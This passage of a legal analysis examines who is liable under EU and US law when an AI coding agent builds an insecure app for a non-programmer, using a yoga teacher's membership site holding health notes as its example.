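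The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state, and a third directive on licensing and supervision. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, a law firm's summary, reports that the regulation will define more exactly when the check applies and how to treat payments that merchants start. Providers will have to offer the check for free and in a form that doesn't depend solely on a smartphone.

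PSD3 and the PSR are not in force yet. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, found that the Council of the EU had adopted both texts on 29 October by 27 votes to none, while Parliament's own tracker still showed the Council's position as awaited. Parliament's second reading, signature and publication come next. These steps look fairly likely to go ahead, since Mondaq's *Payments Insights 6 EU Legislative Drafting Status of PSD3 and PSR* (2026) reports that the chair of the responsible committee promised in May to recommend the texts without amendment.

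### Personal data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the teacher if she is based in the EU or offers memberships to people there. It puts the main duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. She decided to collect injury notes, so she is the controller. These notes are health data, which she can generally use only under a specific exception, such as the member's explicit consent.

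As controller, the developer must take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost (GDPR Article 32). She must also build data protection into the design and limit by default who can access the data (Article 25). Checking that a user owns the health notes they request takes one line of code, so she would probably struggle to justify leaving it out.

The platform that hosts the app is normally a processor, a company that handles data on behalf of the controller, in this case the developer. She may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a written contract, which in practice is a standard agreement she accepts online. The processor must also secure the systems it runs. If a break-in at Lovable or Supabase exposes her members' records, the company is liable for its own failings and must notify her without undue delay.

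Legal responsibility is less clear when the platform's servers were secure but its agent left out a database rule. The platform can argue that its customer is responsible for the rules inside the app. But the platform hosted the data and chose a design that depended on those rules, and its agent wrote them. No court appears to have decided this.

The maker of the underlying model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, often has no role under the GDPR, because writing code doesn't involve members' data. That changes if the teacher lets the agent look through the live database to fix a bug. Article 25 binds controllers, while the regulation's preamble only encourages the makers of applications and services to consider data protection in their designs.

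**Reporting a leak.** The teacher must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably is with health notes, she must also tell the members without undue delay. Weekends count towards the 72 hours, so if a member sends her a screenshot of someone else's notes at 6 p.m. on Friday, she has until 6 p.m. on Monday to tell the authority.

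The breach report should describe what happened, roughly how many people it affected and what the developer is doing about it. For this she needs a record of who requested which notes, and the agent may never have written code to keep one. She can send the facts in stages, but she can't delay the first report until she understands the code. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that pose a high risk. Until such a change becomes law, the 72-hour limit applies.

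### Ignorance of the code as a defence

Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 are relevant to developers who plead ignorance. In one, a Lithuanian public health body had asked a company to develop a Covid-19 app. The court held that the body could be the controller even though it wrote no code and handled no data itself, because it had helped decide what the app was for and how it would work. A developer who describes an app to an AI agent takes part in those decisions in much the same way.

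In a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the court held that a leak doesn't by itself prove poor security, but that the controller has to prove its measures were adequate. The teacher would struggle to do that because she can't identify her measures. The court also held that fear of misuse can count as damage, so Dana might claim compensation without showing that anybody had used her notes.

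The ruling most helpful to her, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. She could argue that she wasn't negligent, since she asked for production-ready code and passed the platform's scan. But the court also held that a controller can be at fault without knowing that it was breaking the rules, if it could not have been unaware of what it was doing. An authority would probably reply that she knew she was publishing health notes through software that nobody had checked.

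The French data protection authority, CNIL, has fined small businesses despite their lack of technical knowledge. In December 2020 it fined two self-employed doctors €3,000 and €6,000 because the way they had set up their own routers and imaging software left patients' medical images open to anyone on the internet. CNIL also faulted them for not reporting the leak. A yoga teacher in the same position could expect a similarly modest fine.

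CNIL has also fined a company for a missing ownership check. In 2019 the property company SERGIC was fined €400,000 because anyone who changed a number in a web address could open other people's rental applications, including copies of identity cards and tax notices. The company had known about the flaw for months. In 2021, after attackers had logged in to a shopping site with passwords leaked elsewhere, CNIL fined the site's owner €150,000 and the contractor that ran the site €75,000. The contractor's fine shows that an authority will pursue a data processor for weak login protection, which matters to platforms that write and host login pages.

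No public fine or judgment appears to be based on an agent having written the code. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warned in October 2024 that AI coding assistants don't replace experienced developers and that developers should check the generated code.

### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against security failures that count as unfair or deceptive business practices. A failure is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. It is deceptive if the business promised better protection than it provided.

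James Grago, the owner of a small rewards website called ClixSense, settled such a case with the FTC in 2019. The site had told users that it used the latest security and encryption techniques, but it stored passwords in readable form, and hackers took data on 6.6 million people. The FTC's order required Grago to have a security programme and regular outside assessments if he kept collecting personal data. Orders like this are typical because the FTC usually can't fine a business for a first offence of this kind.

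Builders can deceive people without meaning to. An agent asked for a home page or a privacy policy may write that the site protects data with "industry-standard security". The teacher then publishes that claim under her own name without being able to tell whether it is true.

In 2025 the FTC also finalised an order against GoDaddy over weak security in its website hosting service. That precedent applies to a platform's failure to protect its own systems, such as the Lovable flaw that exposed customers' source code and chats, but less easily to a flaw that a platform's agent wrote into one customer's app.

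Every state has a law requiring notice of data breaches, but the triggers differ. Many of these laws cover a name together with a social security, driving licence or bank account number. California's also covers medical information, which probably includes the teacher's injury notes, and an email address together with a password that opens an online account. Since January 2026, a business has had 30 days to tell the Californians affected. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, almost certainly doesn't apply, because it covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors.

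### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software that people install. The yoga site most likely falls outside the Act because it is an ordinary website that members open in a browser. If the teacher asks the agent to turn it into a phone app and sells memberships through an app store, she becomes the manufacturer of a product. She would then need a written risk assessment, technical documents and a CE mark, and would have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The server behind the app would count as part of the product.

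Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

Tools that run on the user's own computer, such as Claude Code and Cursor, are products under the Act, and their makers must keep them secure. But the requirements cover weaknesses in the tool itself, and an insecure login page that the tool wrote is part of a different product. A regulator could argue that a coding tool with insecure defaults is itself badly designed, but the Act's wording gives little support for this.

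### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The EU has had such a law since 1985, but lawyers long disputed whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) settles the dispute by defining software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A security vulnerability can make a product defective.

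The new Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues found adopted laws only in Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania, and published bills in eight other countries (*EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, updated August 2026). Where a government is late, Dana can't normally rely on the directive itself in a claim against the teacher.

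The kinds of damage that count are narrow, and the most likely failures of a yoga app mostly fall outside them.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger reads Dana's injury notes | Not by itself; she would claim under the GDPR |
| The app charges her for two subscriptions | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| The teacher loses income to forged memberships | No, for the same reason |
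| An attacker deletes Dana's private practice diary | Yes, if she can't restore it free of charge |
| A member changes Dana's injury note, the app recommends the wrong class and she hurts her neck | Yes, because this is a personal injury |

In the last case, the teacher couldn't reduce her liability by blaming the member who changed the note, because an outsider's attack doesn't reduce the liability of a vulnerable product's maker. Damage to mental health also counts if a doctor recognises it. Dana might therefore bring a claim if leaked notes made her ill, though a court would first have to decide whether the leak caused the illness.

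The teacher would be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product designed or made, or who puts their name on it. Her lack of knowledge doesn't exempt her, and neither does free access if the site is part of a business. A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Programmers have known about missing ownership checks for decades. Freeman and colleagues note that Finland's draft law doesn't offer even this defence.

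A warning on the sign-up page wouldn't protect the teacher from liability, because under the directive a list of risks can't make up for a product being unsafe. She couldn't exclude her liability to Dana by contract either. Dana would have to show that the app was defective and caused her injury, but a court could order the teacher to hand over relevant evidence, which might include the teacher's conversations with the agent. If the teacher failed to produce it, the court would presume that the app was defective.

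**The agent's maker as a manufacturer.** Recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, but this makes them liable for the AI system, whereas Dana's injury came from the yoga app. She could argue that the platform "develops" the app because its agent wrote all the code. She could also argue that the platform supplied a defective component, such as the generated code or the database service, since a component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

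The platform has answers to both. The directive treats source code by itself as information, not as a product. This helps the maker of a tool that only leaves files on the user's computer more than it helps Lovable or Replit, which also host the running app. A component maker is also not liable if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions its manufacturer gave, so the platform would point to the teacher's prompts.

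Much could depend on how a court treats missing instructions, since unstated rules caused most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found. If the teacher never said who may edit injury notes, the platform could argue that her design was incomplete. Dana could reply that the agent chose, without any instruction, to let everyone edit them.

If both the teacher and the platform are liable, Dana can claim the full amount from either, which would matter a great deal if the teacher had no money. The directive expressly protects clauses in which a product's maker agrees not to recover its costs from a supplier of software components, but only if the supplier is a small firm. A small firm must have fewer than 50 employees, and Lovable had 146 in June. National law determines whether a larger platform could rely on such a clause against the teacher.

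The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An app that the teacher published in November stays under the old law until she changes it substantially, for example by giving it a new purpose and adding a danger nobody had assessed. Adding automatic class recommendations based on injury notes could be such a change. She also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after release if it came from an update under her control or from the lack of one. This is a problem for the many builders who publish an app and never return to it.

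### What the terms of service leave to the builder

Contracts, like most of the statutes, place responsibility on the developer. When Lovable disputed Palmer's finding, it argued that customers are responsible for their own data, and Replit leaves the security review to its users. Stripe's agreement makes account holders responsible for refunds, disputed charges, keeping their keys safe and complying with PCI DSS.

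Under OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, the company provides the service "as is", and users must evaluate its output, with human review where appropriate. For customers in most of the world, the terms cap the company's liability at $100 or the previous year's payments, whichever is more. Anthropic's consumer terms have been similar. Both companies do accept some legal risk for output where they judge that they can manage it. They have promised to cover certain copyright claims over what the models produce for business customers, but neither promise extends to security flaws.

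A clause requiring users to review the output makes sense for a programmer. The teacher can comply only by hiring someone, and none of these products would have much appeal if the sign-up page listed a $1,000 security review on top of the $20 subscription. She probably can't challenge the clause as unfair to consumers, because she uses the tool for her business, so it may well be enforceable against her. It doesn't bind Dana, who never agreed to it and keeps her rights under the GDPR and, where it applies, the Product Liability Directive.

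### Whether toolmakers should carry more of the duty

The first argument for leaving the duties with builders is that they choose what their software does. The teacher decided to collect injury notes, earns the money and knows which members should see what. An agent's maker can't know what millions of customers will do with their code, and many of those customers are programmers who change it afterwards. If the maker had to pay for every flaw, it might ban login and payment features for ordinary users or charge prices that only companies could afford. Someone running a freely available model on her own computer would have no toolmaker to sue anyway.

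A builder with no responsibility would also have less reason to take the few precautions she can, such as using hosted checkout, collecting less data or testing with two accounts. She could have avoided the worst of the leak by not asking for injury notes.

Economists who study accident law often argue for putting the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which here points to the platforms. If a platform spent $5 million a year testing apps for missing access rules, that would be roughly 10 cents per project at Lovable's reported rate of about a million new projects a week. Even if only one project in a hundred went public with a login page, the testing would cost about $10 for each of those. A freelancer would charge a builder many times that to review one app once.

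Liability also deters only people who can act on it. A fine gives the teacher a reason to want the missing check but doesn't help them see that it is missing. Most builders will never hear of the cases against the French doctors or ClixSense, but lawyers at Lovable and Replit will. A change to the defaults of those companies' agents would reach every new project at once. The platforms are also more likely to have the money to compensate Dana.

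Responsibility could be divided by the kind of flaw. The toolmaker would answer for protections that practically every app needs, and the builder for rules specific to her business and for the data she chooses to collect. If she overrode a clear warning, responsibility would shift back to her.

The boundary would cause disputes, because an ownership check that is essential for injury notes may be wrong for forum profiles. The audit by Deng and colleagues doesn't show how many flaws each side would be responsible for. A toolmaker with such a duty would also have a reason to make its agent ask the user about everything, because each answer would shift some responsibility to them.

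European law already contains parts of this division, since processors answer for the systems they run and component makers can share liability for injuries. It lacks a clear duty on the company whose agent writes the access rules when data leaks without physically injuring anyone, which is the most common kind of harm. Legislators could add one by making the GDPR's encouragement to application makers binding, at least for companies that both write and host apps for people who don't program. Courts could partly fill this gap without new legislation by treating a platform that writes its customers' access rules as a processor that failed to secure their data.
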